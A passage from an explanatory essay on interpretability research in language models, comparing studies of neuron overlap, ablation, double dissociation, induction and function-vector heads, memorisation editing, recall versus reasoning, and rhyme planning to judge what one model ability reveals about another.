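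One safeguard is to ablate other neurons for comparison. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) uses random neurons and the least active ones. But neither group is likely to contain many of the unusually active neurons, so ablating them might do little damage even if the localizer had found nothing specific to language. Researchers also need to check that ablating the selected neurons does not impair performance on tasks that should not need them.

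### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues made that comparison across 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The physical tasks include predicting whether a rubber duck floats, and the social ones include saying how someone feels after winning a competition. Each domain corresponds to a different network in the human brain, although many of the individual tasks have never been used in a brain-scanning study. They tested six models from four families, with between 24 and 123 billion weights.

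The average Jaccard overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. With sets of 1,000 neurons, that would mean about 229 shared neurons within a domain and 58 across domains. The domains are only relatively separate, since 58 is still far more than the one shared neuron expected by chance. A clustering method given only the overlaps largely recovered the four domains.

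Ablating the neurons for one task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. All six models showed this pattern. The results for each domain are:

| Domain | Number of tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
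| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it supplies about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs and raises the average loss within domains. If each domain counted equally, that average would be 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the two kinds of loss was not statistically significant.

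The losses also depend on the type of ablation. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on the alternative prompt removes the correct information and also gives the model misleading information. Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B. The losses were then between 1.5 and 8.5 points within domains, and about 0.6 or 0.7 points on tasks in other domains. They were still larger within domains, but the model could do most of each task without the correct information from these neurons.

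### Is it only the subject matter?

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so they might use the same neurons simply because they are about similar things. Han and colleagues tested this first with GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights. It got 77% of the language pairs right, but no more than 9% in any other domain, where guessing would give 25%. It usually preferred the same answer to both prompts in a pair. Most of the separation between domains disappeared too, and the rest came mainly from language, the only domain where GPT-2 could do the tasks.

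This shows that the prompts and the method don't produce the four groups automatically. It is weaker evidence against the subject-matter explanation, because GPT-2 is nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models and presumably represents meaning less well.

A second check is more persuasive. Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using four measures that ranged from shared words to the meaning of whole sentences. They scored each grouping by its agreement with the four domains, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The groups based on neurons scored 0.78, while the best prompt-based groups, which used sentence meaning, scored 0.39.

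Being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after Han and colleagues controlled for each of these measures. But its coefficient was only 0.14 when they controlled for sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three. Similar subject matter therefore seems to explain part, but not all, of the overlap.

### Circuits that share few parts

Hanna and colleagues had already compared language with other abilities in five smaller models, with 2 to 8 billion weights. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2026. Five of their tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word. The others tested knowledge and reasoning, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box.

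Their main analysis looked at the connections between components. For each task, they ranked the connections by estimated effect and found the smallest top-ranked set that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried activations from the alternative prompt. They call this measure faithfulness:

F = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted)) / (m(full model) − m(corrupted)).

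Here m measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. If the full model scores 4, the fully corrupted model scores −2 and the circuit scores 3.1, then F = 5.1 / 6 = 0.85.

The circuits had little in common. The median Jaccard overlap (which Hanna and colleagues call intersection over union) was 15% between two language tasks and 11% between a language task and another kind of task. Nearly all the overlaps were larger than expected by chance, but the language tasks did not form a distinct group. The highest overlap, 43%, was between the circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country from its capital.

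A different comparison did separate the two kinds of task. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the model's performance it preserved. A circuit for one language task typically preserved 11% of performance on another. Between a language task and another kind of task, the figure was 1% in one direction and 5% in the other. A clustering method that sorted tasks by which circuits could perform them put all five language tasks together.

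Overlap and cross-task performance can give different results because overlap counts every connection equally. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share ten. Their Jaccard overlap is only about 5%, but if those ten account for most of the performance on both tasks, each circuit may perform the other's task quite well. Even so, 11% is low, so any mechanism the language circuits share is only a small part of what each one requires.

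### Why the two studies differ

The two studies differ mainly in the overlap they found between language and other tasks, which was 11% in Hanna and colleagues' study but only 1.0% in Han and colleagues'. Their figures for overlap among language tasks were closer, at 15% and 9.9% respectively.

One reason may be the choice of components. Hanna and colleagues treated each feed-forward layer as a single component in their main analysis, and every circuit included all of these layers. Two tasks that used different neurons in the same layer could therefore seem to share a component. However, removing the connections common to all the circuits lowered the median overlap only from 11% to 10%.

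Hanna and colleagues also repeated the analysis at the level of neurons, and overlap still did not pick out a language group. But they use "neuron" to mean a single number in the output that a component adds to the residual stream, while Han and colleagues use it to mean a unit inside the feed-forward layers, which can affect many of those numbers. Hanna and colleagues' finer analysis therefore does not directly test Han and colleagues' later result.

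The selection threshold probably matters more. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from the top 0.1% of neurons to the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. These figures are close to Hanna and colleagues', but this may be a coincidence because the components are different. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random 5% sets would have a Jaccard overlap of only about 2.6%. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points in other domains. The most important neurons seem fairly specialised, while many less important ones seem to serve several domains.

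The tasks also differ. Han and colleagues included many closely related tasks, such as addition in digits and addition in words, and three of their eight language tasks test whether a word like "this" or "those" agrees with its noun. Near-duplicate tasks raise the average overlap within a domain, as the two capital-city tasks did in the earlier study. Hanna and colleagues' language tasks were more varied.

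Model size could also matter. Hanna and colleagues' models were smaller than any of Han and colleagues' main six and were not trained to follow instructions. Larger models might divide the work more sharply. But the smaller models could do most of the tasks, so GPT-2's failure on reasoning problems is not a good guide to them.

Neither study changes these choices one at a time to get from one set-up to the other. The threshold is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement, because changing it within a single study had a large effect. The results agree more when researchers test what the components do. Ablation and cross-task performance both separate language from other abilities, while overlap does so clearly in only one study.

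### Double dissociation

Suppose ablating some neurons impairs recall but leaves planning intact. The two abilities might use different mechanisms, or planning might use the same mechanism less intensively. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares the second possibility to a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run, although both use the knee.

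A double dissociation, where one kind of damage impairs A and spares B while another impairs B and spares A, is harder to explain in this way. Han and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-32B. They asked the model how a rubber band would behave after several days in a hot car. When they ablated its language neurons, it made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they ablated its neurons for physical reasoning, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

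Psychologists have often taken double dissociations as evidence of separate modules, or specialised parts of the mind. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes two patients with reading disorders. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete words, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. One might conclude that the brain has a separate system for each kind of word.

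*Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) showed that a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities depend on separate modules. Plaut used a neural network that had learned to read 40 words by converting letters into meanings and meanings into sounds, with no part reserved for abstract or concrete words. Damaging the connections from the letters mainly impaired the reading of abstract words. Damaging the connections to "clean-up" units, which corrected errors in the meanings, mainly impaired the reading of concrete words.

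The difference came from how much each kind of word relied on each set of connections. Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, they could therefore make better use of the connections that refine a meaning, and depended less on those that carry information forward from the letters. Both kinds of word used both sets, and the network could not have read any word if Plaut had removed all the connections from the letters.

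Bullinaria does not think this result overturns the usual reasoning. The two sets of connections do different jobs, so he sees the dispute as largely about what to call a "module". He has a fair point about the word, but the network still did not have separate mechanisms for abstract and concrete words, so it would have been wrong to infer them from the double dissociation.

Chance can also produce double dissociations. Malharin and colleagues trained a simpler network ten times and made ten copies of each version, giving them 100 simulated patients. Random damage to the connections between letters and meanings usually impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, but some patients showed the opposite pattern at every level of damage. They counted any difference between the two kinds of word, however small, so some cases could be ordinary variation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean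 Much* makes a similar argument about another network, where the apparent dissociations fell at the two ends of a bell curve.

Bullinaria found that small networks are especially prone to accidental dissociations, because losing one unit can change an answer. These disappeared when he and Chater used networks with many more units than the task required. Each hidden layer in Plaut's network had only ten units, so some of his individual lesions may have had misleading effects. But chance does not explain why damage at the two sites usually had opposite effects.

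Experiments on language models are less vulnerable to chance than studies of two patients, because researchers can ablate the same model repeatedly and average over thousands of prompts. But repeating an experiment does not rule out Plaut's explanation. A double dissociation between recall and planning would show that each ability relies more on some components than the other does, but both could still need some of the same components. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for discovering cognitive structure, and that each case needs support from other evidence.

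### What overlap can miss

Two abilities can share many components without either being much evidence for the other, because the shared components might only process the format of the prompts. In seven of Han and colleagues' nine physical tasks, the model gets two labelled examples and has to label a third. Neurons that copy labels from the examples would help with all seven tasks, even if they played no part in reasoning about physics.

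Matched prompts exclude some of these neurons, because a neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero. Neurons that help select the final answer remain, since the two prompts have different answers. Testing each ability in several formats would help identify those neurons.

To test whether their circuits overlapped only because all the tasks used language, Hanna and colleagues added a task with plain sums and another in which the model repeated the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the language circuits by 9% on average. Much of the overlap in the main experiment therefore probably comes from components that the model uses for almost any text, including text without ordinary sentences.

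One capacity can also depend on another when the two share no neurons. Suppose one group of neurons detects a deadline in the prompt and a separate group uses it to order the tasks. If the first group passes on the wrong deadline, the model cannot schedule the work correctly. An experimenter who measured only overlap would miss this dependence, but might find it by ablating the first group and testing scheduling.

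A researcher who ablates one set of neurons might miss a shared mechanism if backup components take over. She can measure which other neurons have become more important, ablate those as well, and test the model again. If planning then fails, it depended on a function that several components could perform. She also has to check that the model can still do unrelated tasks, because removing enough components will damage everything.

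Ablations that swap activations between matched prompts can miss neurons that the model needs. For example, a neuron that responds to the plus sign may have exactly the same activation on "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Replacing one activation with the other then changes nothing, even if the neuron is essential for addition. The ablation reveals only the neurons that help the model distinguish the two problems.

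Han and colleagues found that ablating language neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by less than half a point. The model has to read a physics problem to solve it, so this result can't mean that physical reasoning works without language. The selected neurons deal with distinctions such as singular and plural, which rarely affect the answer to a physics question such as whether a duck floats. For the same reason, pairs that test one narrow part of recall could make recall and planning look independent.

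### What would establish the fourth premise

To check the manager's argument, researchers would have to test recall and planning in the model she intends to use, or in one with closely similar internals. They would need several tests of each, with different formats and subjects, and control tasks that make similar demands without requiring recall or planning. If the two share a mechanism, the components that matter for recall should overlap with those that matter for planning more than either set overlaps with the components that matter for the control tasks. The same components should also matter across formats and across reasonable thresholds for counting a component as important.

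Interventions would provide the crucial evidence. Suppose ablating the components used for recall lowers planning scores by 20 points, while ablating components equally important to a control task lowers them by 2. If ablating the recall components also leaves performance on the control tasks intact, general damage is unlikely to explain the drop in planning. Restoring the correct activations to the recall components should then bring the planning score back up.

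Researchers should also ablate the components for planning and test recall. If recall gets worse too, and the damage comes from components that both abilities use, that is good evidence of a shared mechanism. If recall still works, planning may depend on recall but not the reverse. In that case, the manager could learn more from a failure of recall than from a success.

Training that improves the shared components should improve both recall and planning. But training can also improve each ability separately, so researchers would have to check that the improvement in planning disappears when they undo the change to the shared components.

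A null result from a single ablation would not refute the premise. But if researchers used several kinds of ablation, checked for backup mechanisms, and repeatedly destroyed recall without affecting planning, the manager would have good reason to reject the premise for that model and for the kinds of recall and planning tested.

She cannot run these experiments on a model she can reach only through a chat window, because they require access to its activations. The developer could run them, and so could outside researchers who have the weights. Until someone does, evidence from similar open models can give her reason to raise or lower her confidence in the fourth premise, but it does not test that premise in her own model.

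## What evidence of recall supports

Two inferences from recall are easier to check than the manager's, because researchers have already looked inside open models for the links these inferences require. The first is that a model that can find and repeat something from its input can also learn a new task from examples in that input. The second is that a model that knows many facts can also reason. Both inferences turn out to be weak for transformers, though they would be reasonable for a pupil.

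### How a model copies

Suppose a model has read "Ada Byrne wrote to Ada" and has to predict the next word. Treating each word as one token, it can get to "Byrne" in three steps:

1. At "Byrne", an attention head in an early layer brings in information about the token before it. That position now carries a record that "Ada" came just before.
2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer looks for a position with such a record and finds "Byrne".
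3. The later head copies "Byrne" to the current position, which makes it a more likely next word.

The later head is called an induction head. It depends on the record the earlier head wrote, so one-layer models don't develop induction heads. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. To find these heads, researchers give a model a string of random tokens twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, they check which heads attend to the token that followed it in the first copy.

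Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to do better on later parts, without any change to its weights. An induction head that matched similar tokens as well as identical ones could do more than repeat strings, because it could continue a pattern that contained new words.

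Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. Early on, each model with more than one layer went through a short phase in which induction heads formed and most of its in-context learning appeared. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational, and they called their case preliminary.

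### Learning a task from examples

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Copying helps with this because names and phrases recur. But people who give a model examples usually want an answer it can't copy. After "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", the model should answer "dry", which isn't in the prompt.

Two groups, led by Todd and by Hendel, found a mechanism that suits such tasks better. Certain attention heads produce a compact representation of the task, known as a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identify these heads by spoiling the examples in a prompt and then restoring one head at a time. They shuffle the answers, so that "hot" might go with "short", and replace the head's output with its average output on proper examples of the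 task. The head's score is

f(shuffled prompt, head restored)[y] − f(shuffled prompt)[y],

where f(...)[y] is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y. If the probability of "dry" is 4% after shuffled examples and 11% once the experimenter restores the head, the score is 0.07.

Inserting the sum of the best heads' average outputs into a run with shuffled examples brought most models' accuracy close to its normal level. The shuffled examples were useless for identifying the task, so the inserted vector evidently supplied that information.

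### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2, which range from 70 million to 7 billion weights. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five, the groups shared 5–15% of their members. But the two scores were related. In most models, the function-vector heads scored higher on induction than at least 90% of all heads, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

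This relationship makes a simple ablation misleading. When the researchers removed induction heads, accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each fell by more than when they removed random heads, but part of the drop came from heads that were also function-vector heads. They then repeated the experiment but spared the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

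The comparison somewhat favours the function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on answers to prompts with examples, but chose the induction heads for where they attend in random strings. They used different tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this bias but does not remove it, so it isn't very surprising that the function-vector heads mattered. The more informative result is that large models could still learn from examples after losing so many induction heads.

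The 2022 measure gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads harmed the prediction of later text more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models got larger. The earlier claim therefore partly holds for the kind of in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues measured. It is a poor basis for claims about learning a task from examples, which is also called in-context learning.

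### Copying comes first in training

The two kinds of head are also connected through training, which ablating a finished model would not reveal. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads became noticeable only at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually changed. The researchers found no head that changed in the other direction.

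Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions, with their induction scores falling as they do more besides copying. The ablations count against that explanation, because function-vector heads mattered even when their induction scores were low. But some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads during training, so copying may not be a necessary step. A direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still appear, and the researchers propose something similar.

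Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the reverse by giving models extra training in copying. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights from scratch, using the same amount of computation for each version of a given size. One version was trained only on ordinary text. Others were also trained on strings of 20 random tokens followed by the same string, the string reversed, or a mixture of the two.

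At the two smaller sizes, the practice produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers. It did not make the models better at using ten examples to learn a simple function, such as capitalising a word or choosing the next item in a series. At 1 billion weights, the model trained on ordinary text was clearly the best at these tasks.

Sabry and Belz conclude that producing a mechanism in a model does not ensure that the model relies on it. Results from their smaller models support this, but results from the largest ones don't. Among the largest models, the one trained on ordinary text learned better than those given copying practice and also had stronger early induction heads, so better learning still accompanied better copying.

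They then removed either the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer or the same number of random heads. The table gives the change in average score on the function tasks relative to the intact model.

| Model size | Ordinary text, induction heads removed | Ordinary text, random heads removed | Copying practice, induction heads removed | Copying practice, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
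| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The smallest model's scores are noisy, as its 17% gain from removing random heads shows, but removing induction heads always did more harm than removing random ones. The harm was smaller in models trained on copying, perhaps because they had spare heads that could do the same work.

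These losses may not contradict Yin and Steinhardt's finding that large models hardly need their induction heads. Sabry and Belz compared removing induction heads only with removing random ones, and did not spare heads that also carry function vectors. Their models have 12 to 24 heads in each layer, so removing even one head per layer removes 4–8% of the total, which could easily include some of those heads. The models also have at most a billion weights, a size at which induction heads may still contribute. When Yin and Steinhardt made the same comparison, they also found that removing induction heads did more damage than removing random ones.

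Accurate copying is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn a task from examples. It is a sign that training has passed an early stage, and it may be a step towards learning from examples. But nearly all finished models can copy, so success hardly distinguishes between them. A Pythia model tested at step 5,000 could have had good induction heads and almost no function-vector heads.

### Deleting what few texts use

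The inference from facts to reasoning concerns information in the weights, so one way to test it is to change the weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, using OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. They wanted to stop the model reciting memorised passages and then see which other abilities got worse.

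The method relies on curvature, which describes how sharply a model's errors increase when someone nudges its weights in a given direction. If a model has memorised a passage exactly, small nudges in certain directions ruin its recitation, so the curvature for that passage is high in those directions. Other texts barely use them, so averaging curvature over many texts separates widely used directions from those that matter to only a few. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for 999 others averages 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 2 for all 1,000 texts averages 2.

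The edit breaks each weight matrix W in the selected feed-forward layers into components that each link one input direction to one output direction:

W = Σ C(i, j) × u(i) × v(j)ᵀ.

Here v(j) is an input direction, u(i) is an output direction, and C(i, j) is the strength of the link between them. Each component's importance score is λ(i) × μ(j), where λ(i) measures how sensitive the model's error is to changes in the output direction and μ(j) measures how strongly ordinary text activates the input direction. Starting with the highest score, the researchers keep components until they have 60% of the total score, then delete the rest. If five components scored 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8, they would keep the first two.

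Merullo and colleagues estimated these scores from about 20 million tokens of text and edited two matrices in each of three late layers. They used memorised passages to choose the layers, but the method itself used no information about which texts the model had memorised.

### What the model lost

The edit nearly stopped the model from reciting memorised training passages. Its effects on other tests varied widely.

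| Test | Score before | Score after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Completing memorised historical quotations exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
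| TriviaQA, with a relevant article in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Logical deduction with five objects | 40.4% | 40.4% | 100% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

TriviaQA is a useful comparison because it includes the same kind of question with and without a source. The model lost 13 points when it had to answer from memory but only 4 when it had an article to read. That fits the earlier evidence that fact recall and in-context recall can be separated. Scores did not fall on either of the two logical reasoning tests in the table, so logical reasoning can't have depended much on the components that the edit removed.

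The edited model did get worse at arithmetic. In one problem, a city has 20 sheep, a second city has four times as many, and a third has twice as many as the second. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160. It could still work out that it had to add 20, 80 and 160, but it got 220 instead of 260.

General damage doesn't explain this pattern well. The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, but so did BalancedSubnet, an older method that learns from examples which weights to remove. BalancedSubnet cut the recitation of training passages to 6.0%, yet the GSM8K score fell only to 61.0% and multistep arithmetic to 27.2%, so a model can lose much of its ability to recite particular passages without losing its arithmetic. However, the model still completed 60% of the historical quotations after BalancedSubnet, which had therefore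 removed less memorised text overall than the edit.

### A shared weakness, or a shared mechanism?

Merullo and colleagues consider it possible that the model does arithmetic by recalling facts, as a child recites a times table. They also suggest that precise calculation may need specialised directions that other texts rarely use. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Even the claim that arithmetic and fact recall share a mechanism goes beyond the evidence. The edit removed a very large number of components at once, so both abilities could have declined even if they relied on completely different components.

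The results for different kinds of fact support the view that the edit removes whatever the model rarely uses. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive, one of the rarer kinds of fact in the test, fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city hardly changed. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge also held up. Without any supporting text, the score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, went from 80.4% to 80.0%, and the score on a set of psychology questions rose by a point. Recognising a correct answer may need less precise retrieval than producing one, so "fact recall" may be too broad a name for what the model lost.

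### Starting with two categories

Two other studies began by sorting questions into recall and reasoning. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 questions of each kind. They looked for layers, attention heads and neurons that behaved differently on the two sets, then disabled them. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling random components of the same total size lowered each by 2%.

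This has the form of a double dissociation, but the evidence is weak. A 15% loss on 30 questions is four or five questions at most. The abstract mentions three families of models, but the experimental section describes only Qwen, and the conclusion leaves the other two for future work. Fartale and colleagues' claim that early layers support recall and later ones support reasoning is also weakly supported. Only three layers consistently favoured reasoning in their checks, and two of those were the model's second and third.

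Another problem is that the recall and reasoning questions may differ partly in whether a model answers from its weights or from the input. One recall question asks for the capital of France. Its reasoning counterpart says that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model can answer by finding "Europe" in the prompt. Other reasoning questions are much harder, such as working out the grammar of Chickasaw, a Native American language, from a few translated sentences.

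Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used more data and a gentler intervention. They took a model's average activations on reasoning questions and subtracted its average activations on memory questions:

r = mean(activations on reasoning questions) − mean(activations on memory questions).

They then added a multiple of r to the activations while the model answered. A positive multiple pushed the model towards its usual state on reasoning questions, and a negative one towards its usual state on memory questions.

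Pushing in the appropriate direction improved 22 of 24 scores across four open models and six benchmarks, and left the other two unchanged. Some gains were large, such as Gemma 2 9B's rise from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning half of a difficult exam benchmark. Gains were between 0.8 and 4.1 points on GSM8K and between 0.8 and 2.2 on PopQA. The researchers had tuned the strength of the push on separate questions, and they had to know in advance which kind of question the model faced.

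When Hong and colleagues suppressed the reasoning direction, scores fell on a version of GSM8K with altered numbers but rose on the memory half of the exam benchmark. The direction therefore seems to affect how a model approaches a question, but these results don't show whether reasoning and recall use the same components.

### Why the studies put arithmetic in different places

Hong and colleagues counted GSM8K as reasoning, whereas in Merullo and colleagues' experiment performance on it declined along with fact recall. Both results can be right, because a word problem requires a model to work out what to calculate and then to calculate it. In the sheep problem, the edited model could still work out what to calculate but had lost some of its ability to do the calculation. Pushing a model towards reasoning might help it work out what to calculate.

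The testing conditions differed too. OLMo 2 7B scored 67.5% on GSM8K before Merullo and colleagues edited it, but only 11.5% in Hong and colleagues' tests. The most likely reason is that Merullo's team had the model write out its steps, while Hong's team mostly studied short answers. An intervention that raises the score from 11.5% to 12.3% provides little evidence about how the same model reasons when it can write out its steps.

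The more important difference is in how the studies grouped the tasks. Fartale and colleagues and Hong and colleagues decided in advance which questions were recall and which were reasoning, then searched for internal differences. That design could show that the two groups differ, but it was unlikely to show that some tasks were in the wrong group. Merullo and colleagues chose what to delete without using any of the arithmetic, fact or logic tests, so the grouping that appeared afterwards was not built into the method. Their benchmarks are also far larger than a set of 60 questions. Their result therefore deserves the most weight, though their detailed comparison of abilities comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

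All three studies count against treating fact recall as good evidence of reasoning. They suggest that a model can lose much of one while keeping most of the other, or move towards one at the expense of the other. None of them rules out a smaller overlap between the two. A model reasoning about a company's chief executive will go wrong if it can't recall who that is and has no source to consult.

### Memories that depend on reasoning

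In some models the dependence is reversed. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on tasks with clear rules, but labelled about 5% of the training examples with wrong answers. The models could reproduce those answers only by memorising them.

One task used questions such as "Who does Adam's mentor have a crush on?" To work out the answer, a model has to identify the mentor, Drew, and then the person Drew likes. Removing the information about Drew from the model's activations also made it substantially worse at reproducing memorised wrong answers, even though it could in principle have done this by associating the whole question with a name. The damage was greater for questions that the model had to work out.

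The models trained on four-digit addition first learned the correct method and applied it even to sums whose answers in the training data were wrong. They later memorised those wrong answers, which slightly altered the method without replacing it. When Du and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons in a late layer with those from the earlier stage of training, the models lost much of their ability to give the memorised answers, and their accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

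In these models, memory seems to depend on reasoning but not the reverse. This is compatible with the OLMo experiment, where the edit removed memorised text and left logic intact. The dependence also means that if one of these models recalls a wrong answer, that is fairly good evidence that it can work out the right one, though a teacher would conclude nearly the opposite about a pupil. But the memorised answers were exceptions to rules the models had already learned. A capital city's name is not an exception to any calculation, so there is less reason to expect recall of it to depend on reasoning.

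### What counts as one ability

People usually group arithmetic with logic and separate both from general knowledge. Han and colleagues similarly placed arithmetic, logic and code in a single domain, and their ablations gave that grouping some support. After Merullo and colleagues' edit, however, arithmetic declined along with factual recall, while performance on computer science questions and logical deduction held up. The studies examined different models and different kinds of component, so both groupings may be real, since two capacities can share one kind of component but not another.

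A broad label such as "reasoning" can hide such a division. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly reasoning tasks, the edited OLMo model's score fell by 17.6 points on multistep arithmetic and by 22.8 on counting objects, but rose by 4.8 on evaluating true-or-false expressions. Its average across the collection fell only from 49.9% to 47.5%, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that the model's reasoning was almost intact.

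The manager needs to know which operations her project requires, because the name of one capacity may cover several operations that can fail separately. A model like the edited one might find the right clause in a contract and work out which job has to come first, but add up the costs incorrectly.

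## What evidence of planning supports

A model can complete a task without planning, even if a person would plan for it, so evidence of planning has to come from how the model produced its answer. Researchers have mostly looked for this evidence in rhyming couplets, where the second line must rhyme with the first.

### One couplet, two conditions

In an example from Anthropic, Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have planned the second line, by selecting "rabbit" at the line break and then writing words that lead to it, or improvised, by writing one word after another and selecting a rhyme only near the end.

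Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning, which they call forward planning and backward planning. In this couplet, forward planning means that a representation of "rabbit", present before the second line begins, causes the model to end the line with "rabbit". Backward planning means that the same representation causes the model to write a line in which "rabbit" fits.

An experimenter can check both conditions by suppressing the representation of "rabbit" at the line break and having the model write the line again. If the line still ends in "rabbit", the first condition fails. If the model writes "His hunger was like a starving habit", the representation controls the last word but not the words before it, so the second condition fails. If the whole phrase changes to suit the new ending, both conditions hold.

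Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a tool that breaks activations into features, patterns that ideally each respond to one concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which meets both conditions. They could also make it end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, find these examples persuasive but point out that there are few of them and that outsiders cannot repeat the work on a closed model.

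### The same rhyme without a plan

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers found no features that met their test for planning, which is similar to Hanna and Ameisen's. The features that favoured "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where features for speech sounds seem to have combined with features for compulsion, such as "must".

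Both models rhymed, but only Haiku showed signs of a plan, so a good rhyme is not proof of planning. The Gemma-2-2B result comes from one couplet, so it doesn't show that the model never plans a rhyme.

Comparisons across many models lead to a similar conclusion. Maar and colleagues found that models that rhymed well also tended to score well on measures of planning. These correlations weakened when they kept only the cases where a model rhymed reliably, especially the correlation with how early in the line the plan began to have an effect. Reliable rhyming is therefore weak evidence of when a model settles on the rhyme.

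### Do open models plan their couplets?

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. One of their examples begins "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", to which Gemma 2 9B replied "Soaring above where true joy will sing". To change the rhyme, they added a vector to the activations at the end of the first line:

vector = 1.5 × (mean activation for "-ight" lines − mean activation for "-ing" lines).

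The second line became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, the new rhyme appeared about as often as a model's ordinary rhymes. This meets the first condition if what the researchers changed was a plan.

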